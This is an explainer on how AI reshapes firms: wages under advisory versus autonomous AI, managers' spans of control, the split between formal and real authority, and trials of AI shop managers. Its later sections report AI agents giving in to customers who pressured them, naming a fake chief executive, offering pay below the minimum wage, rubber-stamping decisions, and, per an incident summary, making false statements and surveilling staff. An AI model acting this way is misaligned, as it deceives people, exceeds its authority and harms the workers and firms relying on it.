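| Basic, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 | 0.76 | 1.82 | 47% |
| Basic, advice only | 0.425 | 1.56 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 19% |
| Advanced, autonomous | 0.425 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 2.84 | 15% |
| Advanced, advice only | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 2% |

Limiting AI to advice causes a very large loss of output because it leaves most computing power idle. The exact size of the loss means little, since it grows with the number of agents and assumes that the economy never runs out of worthwhile work for them. But the limit lowers output for any amount of plentiful computing power, because firms with autonomous AI could still choose to use it only for advice.

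Most of the extra output from advanced autonomous AI goes to the owners of computing power, who receive 2.13 of the 2.84 units of output. Total pay is only 3% higher than before AI. Limiting that AI to advice would raise total pay by 22%, and about 87% of people would earn more. The conflict is therefore as much between workers and the owners of computing power as between workers with different amounts of knowledge.

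With basic AI, the case for a limit is weaker. A limit would still help the least knowledgeable, and about 61% of people would earn more, but total pay would fall from 0.76 to 0.70. Basic AI's advice has little value, and people who can oversee cheap agents gain a lot from doing so. A government that wanted to raise total pay would need to know how capable AI was before choosing a rule, and would have to revise the rule as AI improved.

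A limit on autonomy is also an expensive way to help people at the bottom if a government can tax computing power instead. In the advanced case, a 20% tax on the rent from computing power would pay for a grant of 0.425 to every person. Nobody would be worse off than in the advice-only row of the table, and most people would be better off. The tax would do no harm in the model, because the amount of computing power is fixed. In practice, it would discourage some investment in new data centres, and a country might find it hard to tax computing power located abroad. But a limit on autonomy would discourage that investment far more, since it would cut the rent to zero.

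The benefits of a limit on autonomy also depend on users actually paying that zero rent. In the model, all firms can use the AI itself for free and pay only for computing power. If a vendor with few competitors charged 0.4 for an adviser, the pay of someone who knows nothing would fall from 0.85 to 0.65. Without competition between vendors, a limit on autonomy could mostly move income from one group of owners to another.

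Real rules would rarely be as simple as either case. Harvey, an AI system for lawyers, automates much document review and contract analysis but can't argue a case in court. Ide and Talamàs expect the effects in practice to lie between their two extremes, depending on how much work AI can do alone across the economy.

### Errors, uneven abilities and a surplus of computing power

AI agents in this economy either solve a problem or pass it on, and never give a wrong answer that looks right. Xu and colleagues add hidden errors and human checks, but only in a single firm that faces fixed wages, so their results don't show how checking would change pay across an economy. If experts have to check what autonomous AI produces, each can oversee fewer agents, and the gains at the top would probably shrink. With advisory AI, the effect depends on who can check the advice. A junior who knows nothing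 can't tell good advice from bad, so the people who gain most in the model might gain much less in practice.

The assumption that everyone uses the same AI is easier to defend. Ide and Talamàs allow several AI systems in an extension of their model. If all the systems need similar computing power, firms use only the most capable one, because it produces more per unit of computing power. They use a weaker system only if it needs much less computing power, which fits the fact that developers sell small, cheap models alongside large ones.

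AI is better than people at some things and worse at others, so it is harder to defend the assumption that all knowledge lies on one scale and that anyone who knows more than the AI can solve everything it can. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024, revised July 2026) therefore gives problems two dimensions of difficulty. A problem might need both legal knowledge and an understanding of the client, for example. In the model, AI knows more than people in one dimension and less in the other. It tries each problem first and passes the ones it can't solve to a person, who spends as long on each as she would on a new problem.

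A hypothetical example shows why better AI can then raise wages. Of every 100 problems, AI solves 40 and passes the other 60 to a person, who solves 20, or one in three. The AI then improves in its weak dimension and solves 30 more, including 5 that she used to solve and 25 that neither could solve before. She now receives 30 problems and solves 15, or half. People solve fewer problems in total, but an hour of a person's time produces 50% more, and her wage rises with it. Her span also doubles, from 1.7 agents to 3.3.

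The result depends on whether people can build on the AI's partial work. If the AI could settle the legal half of a problem and leave her only the client's half, the two of them would already have solved those 25 problems together. The improvement would then only take work away from her, and her wage would fall. So the model with one scale can be too pessimistic about people whose skills differ from the AI's, but only where their work is hard to combine with the AI's.

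In extensions of their model, Ide and Talamàs find that their conditions for gains at the bottom and the top carry over to firms with any number of layers. Their main results on advisory AI also hold, with some qualifications, when computing power is much scarcer.

In the main model, people don't learn from the experts who help them. Many lawyers in Litera's survey worried that automating routine work leaves juniors with fewer chances to learn. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models how knowledge passes from experts to novices. In its model, novices accept lower pay, as low as zero, in exchange for training that will raise their later earnings. When an expert replaces her juniors with AI agents, that training ends, but a model with fixed knowledge includes only her immediate gain.

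The most important assumption for policy is that there is always more worthwhile work than people and AI agents can take on. The main model therefore has no unemployment, because it is worth giving even the least knowledgeable person a problem to try. In another extension, Ide and Talamàs assume instead that computing power exceeds the available work. Everyone who knows less than an autonomous AI then loses her job, which would be 85% of people at a = 0.85. There is still a hierarchy, in which AI does the routine work and the most knowledgeable people handle the problems it can't solve.

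Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, argues that autonomy becomes critical in this case. He expects even very capable autonomous AI to mostly advise people as long as computing power has a price. He is right about roles, since AI would advise about 85% of people at a = 0.99 in the example used here. But he is not right about pay, because advice from autonomous AI still carries a rent, and someone who knows nothing would earn only half as much as with advisory AI.

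Garicano expects that once computing power is free, autonomous AI will replace nearly everyone if it is good enough, while advisory AI will bring a "great compression" of wages. Limiting autonomy would then protect jobs as well as pay at the bottom, so the case for it would be much stronger than in the main model. Computing power would earn no rent, so taxing it instead would raise no revenue, and a government would have to tax the owners of scarce opportunities for work.

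## A manager whose coordinating work is partly automated

In the models so far, the senior person's job is to answer questions that juniors can't. But real managers spend much of their day assigning work, reading progress reports, settling clashes between colleagues' plans and approving their next steps. AI can take over some of this coordination, for instance by writing the progress reports, even if it never answers a technical question. How much that flattens a firm depends on how much of this coordination still needs a person.

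### A limit on the span

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models a manager who spends a share m of her working time on each subordinate. AI reduces m, but only towards a floor, f:

m = f + (m0 − f)/(1 + γK)

Here m0 is the share before AI, K is the firm's stock of AI, and γ is how effectively that AI cuts coordination time. The floor represents important decisions that could take the work in quite different directions, and whose alternatives nobody can easily try first. In Farach's example of a newsroom, AI can write up minor news items, while an editor still decides whether to publish a disputed story.

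A manager has one unit of time, so the largest number of people she can manage is

span = 1/m

As K grows, the span approaches 1/f and can't pass it. If f is zero, the span grows without limit.

Suppose a manager initially spends an eighth of her time on each subordinate (m0 = 0.125), or five hours of a 40-hour week. The table shows her span, counting only people.

| γK | f = 0.05 (two hours a week) | f = 0.025 (one hour a week) | f = 0 |
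|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 13.3 | 16 |
| 4 | 15.4 | 22.2 | 40 |
| 24 | 18.9 | 34.5 | 200 |
| As K grows without limit | 20 | 40 | No limit |

The early rows give little indication of where the span will end up. At γK = 1, AI has halved the part of coordination time that it can reduce, and the spans are 11, 13 and 16. A firm at that point would find it hard to tell whether its floor was two hours or one, although the lower floor eventually allows twice the span.

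If every manager has a span of S, one layer of managers can cover S front-line staff, two layers can cover S², and so on. A firm with N front-line staff therefore needs log N / log S layers, rounded up. For 1,000 staff:

| Span | log N / log S | Layers of managers | Managers at each level, from the bottom | All managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.3 | 4 | 125, 16, 2, 1 | 144 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 3 | 50, 3, 1 | 54 |
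| 40 | 1.9 | 2 | 25, 1 | 26 |

The number of layers changes only when the span reaches 10 and then about 32. As the span grows from 10 to 20, the number of managers falls from 111 to 54 but the firm keeps three layers, so counting layers can miss a large drop in the number of managers.

The manager in Farach's model has the same kind of subordinates before and after AI, so her span can only widen. In the two-layer firm, easier access to experts led the firm to hire juniors who knew less, and their extra questions could narrow the span. If firms responded to easier coordination by hiring people who need more of it, m would fall by less than the formula implies.

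The limit also depends on each extra subordinate adding to the manager's decision time. Some duties take the same time whatever the size of the team. If they take up a share F of the manager's time, her span narrows to (1 − F)/m but still has no limit when f is zero. Such duties are common. *Span of Control*, Harter's analysis for the polling company Gallup, reports that US managers spend a median of 40% of their time on work of their own, such as serving customers. For a manager with that workload and a floor of 0.05, the limit is 12 people instead of 20.

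### Pay differences among managers

Farach ties a manager's pay to her team's output, which rises less than proportionally with team size. In the main numerical example, a manager whose team is twice as large earns 57% more.

In a hypothetical firm, two managers start with equal spans and equal pay, but the firm's AI is worth twice as much to one of them because she is more skilled. With no floor, her pay lead keeps growing towards 57%. If both have a floor of 0.05, her lead peaks at about 11% and then falls to zero, because both end up managing 20 people.

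Managers may also have different floors. If one manager needs an hour a week per subordinate for decisions and the other needs two, the first has a long-run lead of 57%, regardless of who uses AI better. Her lead can temporarily exceed 57% if she also approaches her limit faster. With these floors, that happens only if AI is at least 2.7 times as effective for her as for the other manager. If it is four times as effective, her lead peaks at about 62% before falling back. Farach proves that when every pair of managers with different floors fits this pattern, pay inequality across the group also temporarily exceeds its long-run level.

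The September 2026 version corrects two claims in an earlier version, whose model had no floor. The first claim was that inequality among managers rises faster when AI favours skilled managers more strongly. Farach now gives a counterexample with two managers whose skills are 0.25 and 0.5 on a scale that ends at 1. In the model, a stronger bias towards skill makes AI less useful to everyone below the top of the scale, so beyond a certain point it slows the growth of the gap between these two. The second claim was that a floor would leave the four scenarios for jobs and pay qualitatively unchanged, but a common floor eventually removes pay gaps that would otherwise last.

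But the prediction of equal pay requires a fixed group of managers, teams of equal average quality and a fixed rule for sharing output. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the best experts work with the most knowledgeable juniors, so two managers with the same span could still earn different amounts. The long run may also be far off. In one of Farach's examples with a common floor, the least skilled manager gets within 1% of her limit only when K exceeds three million, while the main simulations stop at K = 10.

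### Giving the manager's role to an AI

Farach's AI helps a manager who keeps her job. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, instead let an AI fill any position in the hierarchy. A firm gives a role to the AI if

AI's cost + λ × AI's risk < person's cost + λ × person's risk

where λ is the weight that the firm puts on risk. The AI's cost includes its running costs and a share of its development cost, which gets smaller as the firm uses the same system in more places. Its risk combines unreliability, legal exposure and damage to the firm's reputation.

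Suppose a manager costs $150,000 a year and the firm values the risk of her mistakes at $10,000, for a total of $160,000. An AI would cost $60,000, plus the risk of its mistakes. A bank that fears its regulator might value that risk at $120,000, which brings the AI's total to $180,000, so the bank keeps the manager. A firm that values the AI's risk at $40,000 replaces her, because the AI's total is then $100,000.

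This rule amounts to little more than a firm picking the cheaper option. The further results depend on how costs vary across the hierarchy. Banerjee and colleagues assume that human pay rises steeply towards the top, and more steeply in firms with more layers, while AI's costs rise no faster. Under these assumptions, they state that AI leads a firm to choose the same number of layers or fewer.

That result needs another assumption, the layer-redundancy condition. It holds if a firm with AI that has more layers than the best all-human firm can always remove one without raising its minimum cost. Suppose the best all-human firm has four layers. With AI, five layers then cost at least as much as four, six cost at least as much as five, and so on, so the best number is four or fewer. To get strictly fewer, Banerjee and colleagues also assume that three layers cost less than four with AI.

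The flattening result therefore restates an assumption about the cost of removing layers. Given that condition, the proof uses neither the rise in human pay nor AI's cost advantage. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the condition doesn't follow from their assumptions about costs.

The cost formulas can't easily represent a manager whose coordinating work is partly automated, because they put no value on what managers do. In these formulas, an extra layer only makes people more expensive. If risks don't vary with depth and no other constraints apply, an all-human firm would already have as few layers as possible, so AI could not reduce the number. Real firms have layers because somebody has to coordinate the staff. When a firm removes a layer, that work passes to the remaining managers.

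Farach's model includes this work, so it can be used to check the condition. A firm with 1,000 front-line staff and the same span at every level can go from three layers to two only if each manager can handle about 32 people. With m0 = 0.125 and a floor of one hour per subordinate, that becomes possible once γK passes 14, but with a floor of two hours it never does. The firm could still remove the layer in that case, but its managers would not have time for all the decisions that need them.

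### Which managers are most exposed

Banerjee and colleagues also ask where in the hierarchy AI is most likely to replace people. Replacing a person saves the most at the top, where pay is highest, but it is least feasible there because senior staff answer for the firm's strategy and legal compliance. Multiplying the saving by feasibility gives an index of exposure, which the table illustrates with invented numbers.

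| | Saving per person | Feasibility | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Division head | 60 | 0.4 | 24 |
| Supervisor | 40 | 0.7 | 28 |
| Front-line employee | 20 | 0.9 | 18 |

Supervisors are the most exposed here. But if replacing a front-line employee saved 35 instead of 20, that employee's exposure would be 31.5, the highest in the firm. Exposure peaks in the middle only if feasibility rises quickly just below the top and then, further down, rises too slowly to make up for the smaller savings. Banerjee and colleagues assume this pattern rather than derive it from their cost formulas. They also warn that a fall in the number of middle managers wouldn't confirm it, because researchers would also need to know which tasks the firm transferred and what it saved.

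The layer formula gives a simpler reason to expect middle managers to lose out, even if AI takes over none of their roles. When the span widens from 8 to 20 in the firm with 1,000 staff, the number of first-line supervisors falls from 125 to 50, or by 60%. The number of managers between them and the head of the firm falls from 18 to 3, or by 83%. The second drop is larger because there are fewer supervisors to manage and each manager can also handle more people.

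This prediction depends on spans widening at every level. If only the supervisors' spans widened, the firm would need seven managers in the middle, and both groups would shrink by about 60%. Data on individual ranks could distinguish the two cases.

### What the floor might be, and whether it falls

Farach doesn't estimate the floor and suggests several things that it could represent. They would respond differently to better AI.

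Accountability is one part of a manager's job that a more capable AI doesn't remove. If the law or the firm's own rules require a named person to approve a dismissal, AI can reduce the time she spends reading the file, but the requirement remains until the law or the firm changes who is allowed to decide.

Irreversible decisions also contribute to this floor because they require foresight. A firm doesn't need much foresight when it can try both options and keep the better one. A software team can have AI agents build two designs and compare them, and cheaper AI makes such trials practical for more decisions. But a firm can't close a factory as a trial. This part of the floor should therefore fall faster in software than in decisions about people or plants.

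The third is judgement, the ability to pick the better option before the results are in. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in AI models in *The Tasteful Agent*. They built 502 questions from records of AI agents' work on software and machine-learning tasks, using points where the agent could have gone two ways and the later record showed which was better. They asked 14 models to choose without seeing what came next. Each question was asked with the options in both orders, and a model had to pick the better option both times to get it right, so random guessing would score 25%.

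The best model scored 59.7%. On average, the models scored 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible, but 21.0% when only further work would reveal the answer. Giving two of the models more time to reason made almost no difference.

Farach uses these results to motivate a floor, but they don't show that a manager would choose better. Pan and colleagues' human reviewers almost always agreed with the recorded answers after seeing the outcomes, but the paper doesn't report how often they were right beforehand. If people can't foresee the outcomes either, a manager's time doesn't improve these decisions, and the firm needs her only to take responsibility for them.

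The results don't show that the floor is permanent either. Pan and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate the reasoning of a copy of itself that knew the answers. On software tasks it hadn't seen in training, its score rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. Its advice also raised another agent's success rate on 41 tasks from 14.6% to 33.7%. The advice was about decisions that had come up in earlier attempts at the same tasks, so Farach compares it to institutional memory rather than foresight. A firm that keeps good records of past decisions might lower its floor in a similar way.

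AI could also raise the floor, because a subordinate who works twice as fast with it may bring the manager important decisions twice as often. If each decision takes her as long as before, a floor of 0.025 becomes 0.05, and the limit on her span falls from 40 to 20 subordinates.

### How to measure the floor

Wider spans alone are weak evidence of a low floor. Harter reports that the average US manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier, but the median stayed at five or six. Much of the increase came from a larger share of teams with 25 or more people. A manager can also take on more people by giving each of them less attention. Fortune (2026) describes coaching and mentoring as the first things lost when a boss has 12 people instead of six, and in that case m has fallen because part of the work is not being done.

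*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used software logs to track how 7,137 workers at 66 large firms spent their time in 2023 and 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, received an AI assistant built into their email, documents and meetings. Regular use cut time on email by 31%, or 3.6 hours a week, but did not significantly change time in meetings.

AI might reduce the time people spend in meetings, as well as on email, once whole teams have it. One person can't shorten a meeting alone, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with the assistant. The logs also left out the content of the work, so Dillon and colleagues couldn't separate important decisions from routine updates.

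Farach proposes testing this more directly, by measuring whether the time managers spend per subordinate on important decisions persists as the firm automates routine coordination. Researchers would have to define important decisions in advance, by how hard they are to reverse or how costly and slow it would be to try the alternatives. Otherwise they could count whatever managers still do as part of the floor.

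The test also needs managers with teams of different sizes. Suppose managers with five subordinates spend 10 hours a week on such decisions, and managers with ten spend 14. Each extra person then adds 0.8 hours, on top of six hours that don't depend on team size, so a 40-hour week leaves room for about 42 people. Data from the five-person teams alone would suggest a floor of two hours per person and a limit of 20 people. The comparison could still mislead if firms give their best managers both the largest teams and the hardest decisions. It would be more reliable where team sizes changed for an unrelated reason, such as a manager's retirement.

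## Who decides when an AI can decide too

Decisions that still need a person set a minimum on the time a manager spends coordinating. But a person can hold the right to make a decision and do little more than approve what someone else has worked out. If an AI works it out instead, much of the control can pass to software without any change in who formally holds the right to decide.

### Formal and real authority

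In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled the gap between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over what gets decided. As Park (2026) summarises their model in *Behavioural feasible set*, real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative.

Suppose a purchasing director has to approve every new supplier, and a buyer who has spent a month comparing suppliers proposes one. The director knows that a supplier picked at random would probably be a bad one, and that the buyer wants roughly what the firm wants, so she approves his proposal. She had the formal right to decide, but the buyer chose the supplier. She could win back real authority by studying the market herself, but the buyer would then have less reason to spend a month on the comparison, because she might overrule him. If the firm gives him the formal right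 instead, he works harder, but he may sometimes choose a supplier that is better for him than for the firm.

A firm could also keep the right to decide and ask the better-informed person for advice. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that this can be worse than delegating, because people with different aims distort their advice. Say the budget a plant needs is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000. The plant manager knows the figure and head office doesn't, but the manager always wants $10,000 more. If he decides, the budget is $10,000 too high every time.

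If head office asks the plant manager how much the plant needs and sets the budget itself, he has a reason to exaggerate, so head office can't trust a precise figure. He can credibly say only whether the plant needs above or below $30,000. Head office then budgets $65,000 if he says above and $15,000 if he says below. It misses the right figure by $14,500 on average, so it does better to let him decide. If he wanted $30,000 more than the plant needs, nothing he said would be credible. Head office would budget $50,000 and miss by $25,000 on average, which is still better than overspending by $30,000 every time. Delegating is therefore better than asking for advice only when the two sides' aims are close enough.

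### Why a firm might leave the less capable party in charge

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adds an AI to Aghion and Tirole's model. A firm can choose one of many projects or do nothing, which is worth 0. The best project for the firm gives it 1 and the employee β. The employee's favourite gives her 1 and the firm α. α and β are at most 1 and measure how closely the two sides agree. Most of the other projects are so bad that doing nothing is better than choosing blindly.

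The model has four steps:

1. The firm gives the final decision to the employee or to the AI.
2. The employee decides how hard to work on finding out what the projects are worth. She succeeds with probability h, and a higher h costs her more effort.
3. Whoever doesn't hold the decision right reports what they have found. They can keep a finding back, but they can't lie about it.
4. Whoever holds the right chooses.

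The AI finds the answer with probability a, its reach, at no extra cost, and picks the project that is best for the firm. If the employee is in charge, she chooses her favourite when she has found the answer and otherwise takes the AI's suggestion. If the AI is in charge, her work matters only when the AI has found nothing. The firm therefore gets

employee in charge: hα + (1 − h)a

AI in charge: a + (1 − a)hα

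The employee's reason to work also depends on who is in charge. When she is in charge, finding the answer gives her 1 instead of the aβ she would get on average from the AI's suggestion, a gain of 1 − aβ. When the AI is in charge, her answer counts only if the AI fails, so she gains 1 − a, which is never more than 1 − aβ. Athey and colleagues call this loss of effort falling "asleep at the wheel." A better AI reduces her effort in both cases.

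For example, suppose that she either works or doesn't. Working gives her a 60% chance of finding the answer, but the effort lowers her payoff by 0.15. Let α and β both be 0.9, and let the AI's reach be 0.80. If she is in charge, work gains her 0.6 × (1 − 0.72) = 0.168, which is more than 0.15, so she works. If the AI is in charge, work gains her only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so she doesn't.

| AI's reach, a | Employee in charge: does she work? | Firm gets | AI in charge: does she work? | Firm gets |
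|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | Yes | 0.84 | Yes | 0.88 |
| 0.80 | Yes | 0.86 | No | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | No | 0.85 | No | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | No | 0.90 | No | 0.90 |

If the only AI on offer has a reach of 0.80, the firm should leave the employee in charge, because it then gets both her work and the AI's. This holds even though she finds the answer less often than the AI does, and her choice is worth less to the firm when she finds it. If the vendor then improves the AI's reach to 0.85, the firm is slightly worse off, because she stops working. A firm that could pick any reach up to 0.85 would do best with the AI in charge and a reach of 0.74, just low enough to keep her working. The firm should want the most capable AI it can get only if that AI's reach is above about 0.89.

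Two results hold whatever the cost of effort. If α is 1, the firm never loses by putting the employee in charge, because her favourite project is as good for the firm as any other and all that matters is how hard she works. The firm never loses by letting the AI decide when a is at least as high as α. Otherwise, the answer depends on how strongly her effort responds to incentives. When it hardly responds, the firm gives up little effort by putting the AI in charge. Athey and colleagues state the reverse for one family of effort costs, but this comes from an algebra mistake that inverts a ratio. Their general conditions for effort give the result described here.

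An AI can leave the firm worse off than having none, even if it is free. In another of their examples, with α at 0.9, the firm does better without the AI unless the AI's reach is above about 0.89. This example is rather favourable to people, because an employee without AI works hard enough to find the answer every time.

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems into four types, according to who has the right to decide and whether the firm wants the best AI available. When the AI decides, a very capable system is "replacement AI", as in the last row of the table, and one that the firm deliberately keeps less capable is "unreliable AI", as in the first row. When the employee decides, the firm wants a better "augmentation AI" as long as she keeps up her effort.

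The fourth type, "antagonistic AI", makes suggestions that the employee dislikes, so that she works to avoid accepting them. If one in ten suggestions from the AI with a reach of 0.85 is a project worth only 0.6 to her and 0.8 to the firm, doing nothing becomes less attractive to her. She goes back to work, and the firm gets 0.87 instead of 0.85.

Antagonism can arise without anyone planning it. In an example that Susan Athey gave Miller (2020), some hiring managers prefer people who look like them. If the firm gives them an unbiased AI but leaves them in charge, they may read every application more carefully to make a case for their favourites, so the firm gets more effort but the bias remains. If the firm lets the AI overrule them, hiring becomes less biased but the managers put in less effort.

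Few firms seem likely to buy a worse AI on purpose, and they have cheaper remedies. If the firm in the example could see whether the employee had done the work, a bonus of about 0.01 would get her to do it with the AI at 0.85. The firm would keep 0.87, as much as with the antagonistic AI. Athey and colleagues leave out bonuses to isolate the effect of the decision right. Their result matters most where nobody can easily tell careful work from a quick glance, which is often true of the judgement that firms pay experienced staff for.

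### When the AI also carries out the decision

In this model, when nobody knows how to make a decision, the firm does nothing and no harm is done. An AI that can place orders or send messages may instead act on a wrong answer. Suppose that the AI with a reach of 0.80 does this in another 5% of cases, and that each mistake costs the firm 2. If the AI is in charge, the firm now gets 0.70 instead of 0.80. If the employee is in charge and works, she has her own answer 60% of the time and can ignore the AI's, so the firm gets 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.70, or 0.82. Her advantage over the AI doubles from 0.06 to 0.12.

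She provides this protection only if the AI waits for her decision. If it acts as soon as it has an answer, her right to decide matters only as far as she can undo what it has done. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) therefore calls for stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as executing a trade or deleting a database, than on drafting an email. The same AI can have different rights over two steps of one task. For example, a firm might let it write a refund offer without asking anyone, but not send it.

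An AI may also pass its instructions on to other AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Current AI systems mostly comply unless a request breaks a fixed rule, so a small misunderstanding at the top of a long chain can reach every agent in it. A human clerk might have asked what the boss meant before passing the order on.

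When people can reverse an action, they can let software act first and dispute the decision afterwards. Wikipedia's ClueBot has long checked contributors' edits and sometimes overruled them. At one point it was catching about 70% of the problematic edits identified as vandalism, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2026), whose researchers studied the debates over the bot's approval. After contributors objected to some of its decisions, its developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge it. But a deleted sentence can be restored in moments, and an appeals process helps much less when an AI has already spent a firm's money.

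### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, tried giving an AI this kind of authority in its own office. With Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, it set up a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom and put an AI agent called Claudius in charge. The shop began as a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. In the second phase, Claudius got an AI manager called Seymour Cash.

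| | Could decide | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius, first phase | What to stock, when to reorder, prices, replies to customers | Needed people to restock the shop |
| Claudius, second phase | The same, with better research tools | A person had to be involved in every purchase; Seymour Cash claimed approval of all financial decisions |
| Seymour Cash | Sales targets, requests for discounts, refunds and credit | The people running the trial could overrule it |

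The first phase, in spring 2025, lost money. Claudius turned down a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

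The AI agent Claudius had the formal right to set prices, but customers often held the real authority because it gave in to whoever argued with it. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree. Still, Anthropic concluded that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", since better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures.

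The second phase did go better. It used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and the business grew to include machines in New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare. In one message, Seymour Cash praised Claudius for a day's revenue of $408.75, about twice the target, and put revenue for the quarter at $2,649.20 against a goal of $15,000. (The message gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too little.)

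The AI manager helped much less than these results suggest. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up the entire sale. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with a customer and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic judged that the shop may have started to make money despite its AI manager.

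An approval rate alone doesn't prove that a manager is a rubber stamp, because staff who know the manager's standards may bring only requests that deserve approval. But there is better evidence in this case. An Anthropic engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius was ready to sign, and so was Seymour Cash after reviewing the decision. Both missed that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, until another employee told them.

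Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. That is why no firm in Ide and Talamàs's model puts AI in both layers. Seymour Cash was also a distraction at times, when the two agents spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence."

Two other changes helped the shop more than the layer of management did. First, Claudius had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. Second, a specialist agent took over designing and ordering T-shirts and other merchandise, many of which made a decent profit. Anthropic attributed the agent's success partly to the clear separation of roles. But the trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the models, tools and instructions all changed during the second phase and customers were getting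 bored with haggling.

The formal hierarchy of agents also failed at times. During a vote to choose the AI manager's name, an employee persuaded Claudius that a group of colleagues had all voted for one suggestion. Claudius ended up announcing that a staff member called Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the people running the trial had to step in. Another time, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When a colleague objected that it had no right to employ anyone, it replied that the decision would need the chief executive's approval anyway.

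These were friendly customers who enjoyed testing the system. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that when the Wall Street Journal's staff tried a version, they talked it into giving away its entire stock. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) had already reported that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened.

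### An AI with human staff

In 2026, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Andon Labs is the legal employer of every worker and guarantees their pay.

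In *On Running a Real Business*, Andon Market's AI agent, Luna, writes that it mostly makes decisions such as orders, prices and staff schedules without human input. It goes to "the Board" when tools break, when it lacks an ability or when it is unsure about strategy. Luna must therefore judge when it is uncertain enough to ask, so this limit on its authority works only if it recognises the hard cases.

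It didn't always recognise them. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, lists false statements about the shop, surveillance of employees and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. After five months, the shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Some of that money would have gone on opening the shop, so the fall overstates the running loss. By August, the shop had made sales but no profit.

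The trial's best-known decision was to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days led to a written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. It then lost track of the policy. Andon Labs called the dismissal the first known case of an AI boss firing a human employee, but admitted that "we had to remind her to act", as quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

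In the reminder, a member of Andon Labs' staff told Luna to search its memory for the policy and to consider whether the employee was really the right fit. Luna recommended a formal warning. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, the staff member also told Luna that earlier warnings had been issued, and Luna agreed to dismissal only after further prompting. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

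A person raised the question, supplied the missing facts and pressed for a second answer, and people made the final decision. Luna arguably had neither formal nor real authority over the dismissal. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents may not readily challenge a request, because their training inclines them to please and to follow instructions. An AI's agreement is weak evidence of its own judgement when the person asking has made clear which answer she expects.

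Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models and said the most advanced ones reached the same verdict, while weaker ones hesitated more. If the replays included the human's prompts, they don't show whether a model would have noticed the problem without being asked. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an AI agent called Mona, is a small example of staff knowing more than their manager. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays the company's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When staff explained that they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Staff put the odder purchases on a shelf for customers to see. The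 subordinates were correcting their manager on easy problems, after it had already spent the money.

All these trials were small, and the companies behind them had an interest in publicity as well as in the results. Andon Market ran on newer Claude models than Project Vend, but both used weaker models than the best available in late 2026, so the AIs' specific mistakes will soon be out of date. The division of decision rights may last longer, because in each trial people kept some kind of veto over what the AI did.

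### What a human signature secures

A veto protects a firm from proposals that are worse than doing nothing, but much less from proposals that are merely worse than the best available. Suppose an AI proposes a plan worth 60 to the firm and doesn't mention another worth 100. A manager who can only accept or reject the plan will accept it, because doing nothing is worth 0. She has reviewed the plan properly and made a real decision, but the AI has determined most of the outcome. Giving her three options helps only if the plan worth 100 is among them.

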